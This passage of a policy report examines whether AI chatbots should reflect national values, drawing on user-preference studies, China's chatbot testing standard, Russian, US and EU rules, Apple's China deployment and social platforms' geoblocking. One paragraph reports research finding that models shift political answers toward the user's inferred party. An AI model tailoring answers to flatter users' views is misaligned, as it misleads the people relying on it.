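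This is stronger evidence than the four-system experiment that people choose a model for its values, because the versions shared the same underlying model. It is still evidence about reputation, since people chose before reading any answers. Even for fact-checking political headlines, which is about the most political use of a chatbot, more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning version.

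People may also need a chatbot that shares their politics less than their choices suggest. In a companion experiment, He and colleagues gave 412 people both chatbots in turn. Correct verdicts from either chatbot moved people's trust in the headlines in the right direction, and it made little difference whether the chatbot matched their politics.

The evidence is mixed on whether people want AI that agrees with them. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want a flattering AI that keeps them in an echo chamber. A post on the same blog, *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, cites research in which users preferred personalized chatbots that shared their views, even though these left them less informed. Both findings could be true if people value neutrality when asked to judge answers for bias but enjoy agreement when chatting.

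### From parties to countries

Differences between American parties are weak evidence about differences between countries. Americans have sorted newspapers and television channels by party for years, and Musk's politics are famous, but few Bulgarians could say which chatbot's view of old age is the most Bulgarian. Democrats and Republicans were also choosing among products with the same language, the same laws and much the same local knowledge, whereas a Bulgarian version would differ from an American one in all of these. The American results could also understate demand elsewhere, because a foreign chatbot that gives the wrong answer about a disputed province may offend nearly everyone in the country.

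A national label, at least, does not seem to put people off very much. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the conversation, the Chinese label lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions but not in its competence. The supposedly Chinese chatbot still changed minds about as well as the American one. The researchers assigned the chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have avoided the Chinese one if they could.

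*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the largest study across countries, comes mainly from researchers at Meta. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday requests in a local language and picked the best of four answers to each. One was the default answer from a Llama model, and the other three were written to differ in values. For example, one answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer the comfort of faith, while another might say that healing takes time.

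In every country, people's preferences clustered around the balanced answers but spread widely on both sides. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of people's preferences. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

So there seems to be demand for answers that global models rarely give. But this demand exists within each country, including the United States, so national versions would meet only part of it. The study measured which answers people liked rather than which product they would use, and someone who prefers the religious condolence might not change chatbots to get it.

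Smaller studies find that cultural fit matters in some countries and not in others. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese participants kept slightly more of an AI-written draft when it matched Japan's more indirect style (a score of 0.904, compared with 0.869 for a direct draft). Americans kept nearly everything in either style. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that a more humanlike chatbot made Brazilians keener to use AI again, while one humanlike design made Japanese participants less keen. Each country had only about 400 participants. Both studies concern a model's manner, which OpenAI's policy already allows to vary, rather than its moral or political values.

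None of these experiments measures how much people would pay for a chatbot that shares their values. A researcher could measure this by offering people two equally capable chatbots with different values and monthly prices, then varying the prices. If people were equally likely to choose the chatbot closer to their values and the one that was $1 cheaper, the closer match would be worth $1 a month to them. A company would learn more from multiplying that amount by the number of users than from any survey on whether people want AI to respect their culture.

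### Why consumers stay put

A preference shown in an experiment affects market share only if people act on it, and they have plenty of alternatives. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in the use of leading models by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. The total is about 1,150, which is as concentrated as a market with nearly nine companies of equal size.

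But switching models is inconvenient. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, points out that a chatbot's record of past conversations, and the personalization built on it, are hard to transfer to a competitor. The loyalty in the four-system experiment gives a rough idea of how much habit could matter. Using Törnberg and colleagues' figures, a rival would have to be 0.5 to 1 point closer to a user's politics on their two-point scale for her to be as likely to try it as to return to her usual model. That is a quarter to a half of the distance from the far left to the far right. This estimate probably overstates the effect of habit, since some people return to a model because they like its politics.

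Most people also have few occasions to notice a chatbot's politics. Estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question's wording (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Advice about marriage or an elderly mother reflects values too, but users can easily take it for common sense.

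Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at least weekly in late 2025. The gap disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation. This also suggests that a left-wing slant is not driving Republicans away from AI, since a gap should otherwise have remained among people with similar jobs. But some Republicans may use whatever their employer provides, and others may have switched models rather than given up AI.

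A global product can also meet some of the demand by adapting to each user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that models adjust their political answers to who seems to be asking. The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, tested this with 160 ChatGPT users just before the midterms. Each asked the same questions with the chatbot's memory on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, mostly through changes in emphasis. On a seven-point scale of partisan slant, the shift was roughly a tenth of a point. The finding is preliminary, and an effect this small won't satisfy anyone who wants a truly conservative chatbot, but the adaptation costs the company nothing extra and varies by user rather than by country.

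### What businesses buy

Businesses care more about price, and many have bought models from a country whose official values they presumably don't share. According to a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which The Record covered in November 2026, American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Taboga mentions the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

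OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% of its traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Traffic to these models grew almost fortyfold in that time, but traffic to open models and other competitors grew faster. OpenRouter is only one part of the market, and it attracts the customers who find switching easiest.

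Buyers had previously paid a lot to stay with closed models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at an average of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. Taboga attributes the premium to reliability, integration with other software and the difficulty of switching. For instance, a company that leaves Claude may have to rebuild its connections to other programs. The $1.63 difference should therefore not be treated as the price of American values.

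Businesses that move to Chinese models may still care about values. A model that writes code or sorts delivery complaints rarely has to discuss political topics such as Taiwan. When it does, the customer can retrain it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek R1 and several Russian companies did with Alibaba's Qwen. A business can therefore choose the cheapest capable open-weight model and adjust its values later.

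Banks, hospitals and law firms are more cautious about who supplies their models. Taboga says they need a supplier that documents how it handles data and that they can hold liable, and some worry about Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. These concerns may lead a Bulgarian bank to prefer a European supplier even if the supplier's model reflects values more common in California than in Bulgaria.

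### Governments as customers

Governments are the customers most likely to ask for particular values, but they don't always. According to an opinion article in Defense One (2026), the Pentagon has been bringing Grok into classified systems without requiring a more neutral model, even though Grok's answers had shifted towards Musk's beliefs. The UAE, by contrast, reportedly wanted a version of ChatGPT that would follow the monarchy's political line.

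Government spending on local models is a poor guide to demand for local values, because a government may mainly want to depend less on foreign suppliers. The officials who sign the contract are also rarely the people who will use the chatbot most. A minister may pay for an assistant that praises the government when the clerks who use it would prefer one that is good at spreadsheets.

### The version that hasn't been on sale

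More than a billion people use AI, mostly through global products. This doesn't show that they are indifferent to the values of those products, because they have rarely been offered a local version that was equally good. Suppose a Bulgarian would accept a chatbot that is 5% less useful if its values were closer to hers. If the only Bulgarian model is 20% less useful, she will use ChatGPT, and so will her neighbour who doesn't care about values. Their behaviour will look the same until someone releases a Bulgarian model as good as ChatGPT and only she switches to it.

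The same problem affects politically slanted chatbots in the United States. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that the chatbots on conservative social media sites perform unevenly, so a conservative who avoids them may simply want better answers.

Comparing the number of users of national and global models would not show whether customers choose models that share their values, because the figures would also reflect language, convenience and law. Latam-GPT is meant as a base for institutions to build on, and most of the people it reaches may never know they are using it. A Russian who talks to Yandex's assistant may have chosen Yandex for its search engine or maps. Chinese chatbots are popular in China, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their own products there.

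A global company could measure the demand for local values much better than outsiders can. It could give a random half of its new Bulgarian users a version tuned to Bulgarian survey answers, tell them so, and count how many users in each half were still using the app six months later. Both groups would have the same underlying model, price and app, so the difference between the two counts would be a fair estimate of how much local values help keep users.

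OpenAI may be in no hurry to find out whether Bulgarians would choose a model that shares their values. Although it is best placed to sell them one, it has little to gain from doing so if habit keeps most of them with ChatGPT anyway. A Bulgarian start-up has more to gain, but it has to match the global model's ability and persuade people to leave their old conversations behind.

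## What governments demand and what companies concede

A government can make changing a model's values a condition of doing business, even if customers never push for it. It may ban certain outputs, require models to express approved values, insist on local ownership or hosting, or set conditions on the AI it buys for its own use. Purchasing conditions don't affect the chatbot the public uses unless the company changes its global model to win the contract.

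### China's exam for chatbots

China combines several of these demands in its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorist, obscene or false content. A service that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, report it and correct the model, for example by retraining. Article 20 lets the internet regulator arrange "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

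By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed this filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Another 481 applications had gone through registration, a separate procedure that local offices handle for products built on a model someone else has already filed.

A national standard, rather than the Measures, explains how to tell whether a chatbot upholds socialist values. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 1, 2025, lists 31 risks, eight under the heading of socialist core values, and describes three tests of a model's answers.

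| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample, checked by hand | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or unrest. The first test requires at least 50 questions on each risk, so these three could make up as little as 7.5% of the bank. A model could give unacceptable answers to all of them and still pass with 92.5%, if its other answers were good. It would fail the second test, which requires at least 20 questions on each of the three, or 12% of the smallest permitted bank. A model that answered all of those questions could refuse at most 88% of the bank.

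A developer might then try to make its model refuse everything political, but the third test prevents that. The test has to cover China's system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model may refuse at most 15 of its 300 questions. So a chatbot has to talk about how China is governed, and the first test limits what it can say. Together the tests come close to requiring a positive account of the country, though each one alone looks like a ban or a check on excessive caution.

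In the first test, the standard applies the 90% mark to the model's own output, before any other software processes it. A developer can't pass by adding a filter, so it has to build at least some of the restrictions into the model. When selecting training data, developers must also reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and combine foreign data with a reasonable amount of domestic data.

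Providers are also supposed to update a list of at least 10,000 keywords every week and the question banks every month, and to reassess the model after each important update. A budget for testing four releases a year, as in the invented example, would not cover this work.

It is less clear how strictly officials apply these rules. The testing methods are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the state can enforce the tougher provisions on such a fast-moving industry. But the authorities did take down more than 3,500 products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That campaign covered many kinds of misuse, so the number is weak evidence of how officials grade answers to the political questions.

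Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard. Apple, which had to get its AI service approved in China, isn't listed as a drafter.

### Whether Chinese rules travel

The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't stop a Chinese company from offering a franker model elsewhere.

DeepSeek nevertheless built China's restrictions into R1, the model it released worldwide and Perplexity later retrained. R1 predates the current standard and is only one model, so it can't show what every Chinese developer does now, but the standard gives them all a reason to do the same. If developers have to build the restrictions into the weights and they sell the same weights everywhere, users abroad get the restrictions too.

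This would spread Beijing's rules abroad, much as the Brussels effect spreads the EU's. Bradford expected consumers to object, which is plausible for a chatbot that people use to discuss the news. But a Bulgarian firm that downloads Qwen to sort invoices may never notice the model's answers about Taiwan, and may later use the same model to answer its customers' questions.

Chinese developers could cheaply make a second version for foreigners. If they keep exporting the restricted version, it is most likely because few foreign customers complain. Some developers may also worry about the reaction in China to a model that criticises the Party in English.

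Chinese models used abroad seem to carry over their treatment of particular subjects rather than a whole outlook, since the Qwen models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested fell on the same side of the cultural map as GPT-4o. People who use a Chinese company's own app have to accept its restrictions, unlike those who download the weights.

### Apple's model for China

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs. In the United States, Apple pairs its own models with ChatGPT, which isn't available in China. Apple therefore needed either a Chinese partner or approval for a model of its own, and it seems to have obtained both.

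According to Apple World Today, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, indicated that foreign companies could expect a "difficult and long process" on their own, but a simple one if they used Chinese models that already had approval. Apple first chose Baidu, but Baidu's models fell short of Apple's standards, according to Business Recorder's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring AI features for iPhones*. Apple then considered Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and rejected DeepSeek because its team lacked the staff and experience to support such a large customer. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had picked his company.

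The regulator registered Apple's service in July 2026, a little under 21 months after the first features launched elsewhere in late October 2024. The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* puts the gap at roughly 22 months. Apple also needed permits from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on its phones, and *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that it got them in October. Developers began testing the features on November 4, and as of December 2 Apple planned to release them to the public later that month.

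Reports differ on what Apple built itself. The most careful account is an August Reuters story, published in The Standard as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*. Three unnamed people told Reuters that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China, with Alibaba's help. Reuters could not establish what this model would do alongside the Chinese companies' models, and neither Apple nor Alibaba commented. The Next Web, working from the same story, went further than Reuters when it wrote that Apple had "handed the brain to Alibaba". It also wrote that Baidu's technology would handle search.

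Apple announced in October that Siri, the writing tools and the camera-based search feature can all pass requests to Alibaba's Qwen, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). Qwen therefore plays much the same role in China as ChatGPT does in America. Apple's own model may well run the features that don't use Qwen, such as notification summaries, but this is a guess. Baidu's role is the least certain, because MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* traces it to a single unnamed source.

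Apple probably made a separate model for China. If so, it would be the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own model there, according to Reuters. That suggests the law doesn't strictly require foreign companies to use a Chinese partner's model, although Apple had a partner's help with this one.

Apple also accepted a filter. For models that run on a phone or laptop, the Chinese standard requires a security module that checks the output against keyword lists, keeps logs, and updates itself when the device is online. Code in a test version of iOS 27 closely matches this. TechNode reports that a local company provides the "security mechanism", which downloads and updates automatically. The code also indicates that users' requests stay on the device. This is compatible with the logging requirement, because the standard lets a device store its safety logs for export instead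 of uploading them.

MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) adds that iPhones sold in mainland China will stay locked to the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence abroad. This is the only report of the lock, so it needs confirming. If it is right, the phone would determine which version a traveller gets. A student who brought her iPhone from Shanghai to London would still have the Chinese filter, though no law there requires it.

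The government must also approve updates to the models, so the arrangement has no end date. Apple kept some protections for users. Its phones will ask permission before sending a question or a photo to Qwen, people can leave Qwen switched off, and Alibaba has promised not to train on the requests.

Apple may not have had to give up so much. Reuters mentions the missing AI features as one possible drag on its sales in China, but iPhone shipments there rose 24.4% in the second quarter of 2026, when buyers still couldn't get them. MacRumors describes Apple as the fastest-growing phone brand in a shrinking market. Perhaps Apple expected the missing features to hurt sales more as its rivals' assistants improved.

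None of this shows how the Chinese version will answer a question about Taiwan or an elderly mother. Researchers will be able to find out by putting the same questions to an iPhone from Shanghai and one from London. They should record whether Apple's model or Qwen gave each answer, because the two models may answer differently.

### Values as a legal requirement

Russia's AI law, signed on July 26, 2026, is more openly about values than China's. Developers who want their models to count as "sovereign" or "national" must pass a conformity test, and state support depends on it. A planned benchmark of traditional values is based on a presidential decree from November 2022, which lists values such as patriotism, a strong family, collectivism, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material.

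It is hard to see how examiners would mark such a test. Suppose a woman asks whether she should give up her job to look after her mother. The decree's value of "a strong family" seems to favour yes, but the decree also includes creative labour, and human rights and freedoms. Examiners would have to rank these values before they could mark the answer, and the ranking would matter more than the list. A model can't pass by refusing to answer, because a refusal expresses no values.

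The law is also less coercive than it sounds. Lawmakers dropped a proposed ban on foreign models, and developers that don't want official status or state support can skip the values test. A broad ban might have covered Russian companies' own products, since several of them run on retrained versions of Qwen. The timetable extends to 2032, so the benchmark could change considerably before it has much effect. For now, the values test is more like a condition on a subsidy than censorship, though the difference may be small for companies that depend on state contracts.

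Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on March 1, 2026, refers to Vietnamese cultural values among its general principles. What this requires of anyone is unclear. Developers can't test for compliance as they can with the Chinese standard, and reasonable people in Hanoi would disagree about whether a chatbot's advice on divorce respects their culture. A general principle mostly affects how officials interpret a law's specific duties. This one could matter if a ministry cites it when asking a company to remove something, but until then a company can probably comply with it without changing anything.

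### Washington as a customer, Brussels as an inspector

The American government has tried to influence model values mainly through its own purchases. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so its standard of neutrality favors one side.

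The obligations on companies are modest, however. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 mostly requires paperwork. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and collect documents from the seller, such as a summary of how the model was built and tested and its rules on acceptable use. They also need a way for staff to report bad answers. The guidance sets no national test questions or passing score. A developer with a strong slant could arguably comply by disclosing it. The Pentagon has been adopting Grok without asking for a more neutral version.

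The order doesn't regulate what chatbots tell the public, and a law that did would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment. But a developer that would rather maintain one model than two might adjust its global model to suit federal buyers. A user in Nairobi would then get answers shaped by an American purchasing rule. The company could avoid this by making a separate version for the government, so any effect abroad would be the company's choice.

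European law can affect how a model behaves without dictating which party or policy it should favour. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice counts harmful manipulation among those risks. A developer that has to show regulators its model won't manipulate people at scale may well train it to be more cautious about elections.

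These duties can change a model's values without requiring local values. They also give a developer no particular reason to treat Europeans differently, since it can offer the same less manipulative model in other countries.

### When governments blocked Grok

Governments apply most of these rules when they approve or buy a model. In the disputes over Grok, they reacted to answers it had already given.

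In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts on the social network X after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. Elon Musk's company xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts and would stop hate speech before Grok published it. But Grok had also caused widespread disgust that week by praising Hitler, so the Turkish order can't explain much of xAI's response. Turkey had also blocked only particular posts, so xAI had little to gain from making concessions.

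Indonesia and Malaysia went further in January 2026 and blocked Grok altogether, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Within days X restricted the editing of photos of real people. It also promised geoblocking, which would switch off the generation of images of real people in revealing clothes only in countries where these are illegal. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia did so at the start of February, on condition that X kept its promises.

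The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks seem to have worked, although regulators in Britain and California were also investigating the images. The demand was easy to meet because hardly anyone defends such images, and xAI could reduce them by limiting one feature. Neither government was asking xAI to make Grok reflect Indonesian or Malaysian views. A demand that Grok praise a ruling party would have been much harder to grant, because users in other countries would have objected to the change.

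### Comply, partner, withhold or leave

xAI complied by changing its own product. Apple found a partner in China, which spares it some embarrassment. If Qwen gives the Party's line on Taiwan, the user has chosen to ask Qwen, and the answer comes from Alibaba. In the terms of the cost formula, the partnership lowers S, the profit lost in other countries. That protection doesn't extend to the model Apple reportedly trained itself.

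Apple chose to withhold Siri AI, its new assistant, from iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 in the EU. On its *macOS 27* page, the company says it can't ship the feature there because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals. *Apple Intelligence llegará a China con iOS 27.3 tras dos años* (Luis A., 2026) reported that Europeans were still waiting in October. Although the dispute has nothing to do with model values, it is a useful comparison because Apple accepted a government-approved filter in China but refused, or at least delayed, a change that European competition law required.

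Apple has withheld Siri AI in both Europe and China, so the European decision doesn't show that Apple objects more to competition than to censorship. Withholding the assistant costs Apple little because it makes its money from phones, and Europeans can still buy an iPhone with the older features. A company that sells only a chatbot has fewer options. It can remove image generation or block election questions, but if a government objects to the answers themselves, the company can withhold them only by leaving the market.

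OpenAI and Anthropic keep their rules intact by staying out of China, but they give up a very large market. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) puts the number of users at 602 million in December 2025, up from about 250 million a year earlier. Staying out protects the companies' consistency more than anyone's access to information, since it leaves the Chinese public with no legal way to compare a local model with a leading American one.

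### Where bargaining power comes from

A government's power comes most obviously from the size of its market. At the invented margin of $10 per user per year, a company that won 5% of China's users would earn about $300 million annually. The same share of a country with 10 million users would earn it $5 million, which might not pay for a serious round of testing.

But market size explains less than one would expect. OpenAI would gain a lot from entering China, yet it has not made the concessions that entry would require. China can't pressure it by threatening to block it, because it has no business there to lose. Apple, however, already sold phones, computers and services in China, and AI was becoming part of all of them. A government has most power over a company that already earns money in the country, even if the money comes from something other than AI. This also helps explain why Russia's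 law targets Russian developers, since the leading American chatbot companies don't officially sell there.

A threat to block a product also has to be believable. China has the technical means and has used them against foreign websites for years. It also has domestic substitutes. On the day it registered Apple's service, it approved six others for smartphones, including Huawei's and OPPO's, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026). If talks with Apple had failed, Chinese customers could have bought a phone with a comparable assistant from a Chinese company. A threat from a government without substitutes is less believable because blocking the product would also hurt its own students and businesses.

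Foreign models can also serve as substitutes. Indonesians who lost access to Grok could still use ChatGPT or Gemini, so they lost little. If every large developer had refused the same demand, Indonesia would have had to choose between dropping the demand and cutting its people off from all the best models. A small country can therefore have considerable power over a single company even if it has very little over the whole industry.

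Some governments can make up for a small market by offering companies more than customers. The UAE has around 11 million people, but it also offers OpenAI investment and computing power. A government can also ask for less. Indonesia's demand was easy to meet, and companies would similarly agree to filter a few banned topics for most countries.

Open-weight models weaken all of these threats. Once people have downloaded a model, a government can't easily block it, and the developer can't change their copies. China has tried to deal with this through rules for on-device models that put the filter on the phone. The rules work because Apple and Huawei control what runs on their phones and want to keep selling them. Nobody has the same leverage over a student who runs a retrained copy of DeepSeek on her own laptop.

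## What social platforms did with the same choice

Social media companies had to choose between global and local rules long before AI companies did. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok operate both in countries that ban gambling, blasphemy or criticism of the ruling family and in countries that allow all three. Most large platforms now use one set of rules worldwide, plus geoblocking, which hides some content or features in a particular country.

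### How a post disappears in one country

A ministry might ask Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, to take down a post mocking the president. According to Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law*, staff first check the post against the Community Standards, the company's global rules. If the post breaks them, Meta removes it everywhere. Otherwise, Meta's lawyers check whether the request is valid and whether the post breaks local law.

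Meta then applies a five-part human rights test to the post. It considers whether the law meets international standards, whether the government has a legitimate aim, whether the restriction is necessary, and whether a narrower one would be enough. Finally, it considers "external risks", such as fines, arrests of employees or the blocking of Facebook. If Meta decides to act, it hides the post only in the country concerned. It tells the author and shows a notice to people there who try to open the post.

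The last part of the test doesn't fit well with the others. A threat to arrest Meta's staff can make Meta more likely to comply with a restriction, but it doesn't make the restriction any more compatible with human rights.

The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) publishes training material for people who write and enforce platform rules. Its *Regional Considerations* distinguishes two forms of geoblocking. View blocking lets anyone post a joke about the Thai king but hides it from people in Thailand. User blocking stops people in Thailand from posting the joke but lets people elsewhere post it. The geoblock X promised for Grok's images of real people was user blocking. Platforms use a person's IP address, phone GPS, stated home country or behaviour to work out where she is.

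According to TSPA, large platforms often apply the strictest rule of a major market everywhere if the rule is uncontroversial elsewhere and causes no serious business problem. For example, many platforms exclude children under 13 worldwide because an American law restricts collecting their data. This resembles the Brussels effect, but it wouldn't work for a ban on criticising a king, which would be controversial in other countries.

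### Indonesia's gambling posts

Facebook restricted 17,807 items under local law worldwide in the first half of 2019, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2019). Five years later, the half-yearly total for Facebook and Instagram was about 8,000 times as high, based on Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Period | Items restricted under local law |
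|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 148 million |
| Second half of 2024 | 84.6 million |
| First half of 2025 | Over 35 million |
| Second half of 2025 | Over 27 million |

Gambling posts in Indonesia accounted for over 84 million of the 84.6 million items in the second half of 2024. In October 2023, the Indonesian communications ministry told Meta to delete gambling content within 24 hours or face a referral to law enforcement, according to Digital Policy Alert. Meta normally reviews reports individually, except where the law obliges it to find banned posts and hide them automatically. It began including these automated blocks in its figures for the second half of 2023.

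Few of Meta's restrictions in Indonesia follow a request. According to its *Indonesia* page, Meta hid more than 27 million items there in the second half of 2025, and only about 24,000 of them came from ministry reports.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the fall in the totals since 2024 to fewer automated blocks in Indonesia. Political restrictions are too few to affect the totals much, so the fall doesn't mean that governments have become more tolerant. In the second half of 2025, Meta hid over 5,300 items in Vietnam under laws against distorting information or insulting people and organisations, according to its *Vietnam* page. Meta's *India* page lists over 9,000 items hidden on the instructions of government bodies, and over 22,000 more under court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians.

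The automated blocks didn't satisfy Indonesia either. In March 2026 the communications minister made an unscheduled visit to Meta's Jakarta office, and the ministry complained that Meta had acted on only 28.47% of the content the ministry had flagged, according to Arise News' *Indonesia Issues Stern Warning To Meta Over Online Gambling And Disinformation*. An AI company that makes a local version to avoid a ban could also find that the government is still dissatisfied.

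Even at this scale, Meta restricts far less content under local law than it removes under its own rules. In the first quarter of 2025, it removed over 790 million pieces of content from Facebook and 169 million from Instagram for breaking the Community Standards, according to Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025). It restricted about 18.5 million under local law. Global removals were about 50 times as common, even though the figures leave out spam.

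Later that year Meta estimated that about one removal in ten was a mistake. At that rate, it would have wrongly removed close to 100 million pieces of content in the first quarter, about five times as many as it hid for governments. Outside Indonesia, most people who lose a post lose it under the global rules, whether or not those rules were applied correctly.

### Saudi Arabia and Vietnam in 2026

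The number of items is also a poor measure of their importance. In August 2026 a Saudi regulator sent Meta a prosecutor's order against 183 Instagram accounts and Facebook pages and profiles, according to Meta's *Case studies*. Their content included political satire and reporting on regional conflicts, some of it from media and civil society organisations. Meta hid 91 of the 183 in Saudi Arabia and removed the other 92 worldwide for breaking its Community Standards.

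Those 92 won't appear in the local-law figures, because Meta leaves out anything it removes under its own rules, whoever reported it. A government can therefore have a critic removed worldwide if it finds a global rule the critic has broken. Some of the 92 may well have deserved removal, but Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals in mid-2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If those rates also held for the Saudi list, about eight accounts were removed worldwide by mistake.

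The Saudi requests had begun months earlier. ALQST's *Meta blocks human rights accounts from reaching audiences in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Meta made the Facebook page of ALQST, a Saudi human rights group, unavailable in the kingdom from April 30. Meta did the same to the account of the researcher Abdullah Alaoudh. X had received similar requests but had not complied by May 20.

By November, X was no longer an exception. DAWN's *Meta, X, YouTube, Snap, TikTok* (2026), a statement by Democracy for the Arab World Now and four other rights groups, lists X among five companies that had restricted more than 300 accounts inside Saudi Arabia at the government's request. The groups campaign against these restrictions, and ALQST is among those affected, but Meta itself confirms much of the pattern. The companies don't seem to have resisted Saudi Arabia together, though a government may have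 little power over an industry that does.

Meta resisted Vietnam more successfully. The Ministry of Public Security demanded that it block 100 pages and profiles linked to activists and political organisations abroad. Meta temporarily hid 23 of them in Vietnam and took no action on the rest, although the ministry could have restricted Meta's services.

The ministry also wanted Threads to change its algorithms so that fewer people would see posts about a traffic incident in 2025. Meta removed certain topics from the app's trending list in Vietnam but left the posts in people's feeds and search results. It says it did this to keep Threads available in the country.

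Of these cases, this comes closest to a chatbot changing its emphasis. Every post about the incident stayed up, but Vietnamese users were less likely to see one. Meta notified the owners of the 23 hidden pages, but its account of the trending list doesn't mention notifying anyone, and a trending topic has no single author to notify.

### TikTok's country rulebooks

TikTok went further than geoblocking and tried different rules for different countries. In September 2019 the Guardian reported on TikTok's leaked moderation guidelines. According to PinkNews' summary of that report, *TikTok censored all positive LGBT content in countries deemed conservative* (2019), TikTok had several sets of rules, including a "strict" one for conservative countries. That set banned videos of same-sex couples holding hands, even in some countries where homosexuality had never been illegal.

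A former TikTok supervisor in Turkey told Middle East Eye that the company at first didn't want videos of people with dogs because it thought Turks would find them un-Islamic, although local government agencies in Istanbul shelter or feed as many as 130,000 dogs. The supervisor also said one manager wanted to delete videos from villages and shantytowns because "they were looking stinky". These details come from one former employee, but a TikTok spokesperson conceded that the company had taken "a blunt approach" in its early days to minimise conflict.

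If her account is right, TikTok based its rules for Turkey on a foreign manager's idea of the country, and the developer of a local chatbot could make the same mistake.

TikTok said it had dropped the bans on LGBTQ+ content earlier in 2019, according to Out's *TikTok Banned LGBTQ+ Content and Mocking Trump in Certain Countries*. If so, publicity from the leak can't have been the reason. TikTok told Middle East Eye it was giving local teams more authority. In a statement about Turkey, TikTok (2021) pointed to its common Community Guidelines. In a letter to Human Rights Watch and Article 19, a free-expression group, TikTok (2023) said it worked with three Turkish fact-checking organisations and an advisory council of academics and civil society experts from the region.

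So TikTok also ended up with common rules, local advisers and, according to the rights groups, geoblocks in Saudi Arabia. But moderators can still apply common rules differently in different countries. TikTok removed about 11.8 million videos in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Lebanon in the last quarter of 2025, according to *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (Arab News, 2026). That figure doesn't show whether moderators would have allowed the same videos in Italy.

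### Whether German law spread

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect on January 1, 2018. It required large platforms to let users report illegal posts easily and to remove those posts quickly. If platforms had responded by applying German speech law everywhere, NetzDG would be a good precedent for one country's rules shaping a global chatbot.

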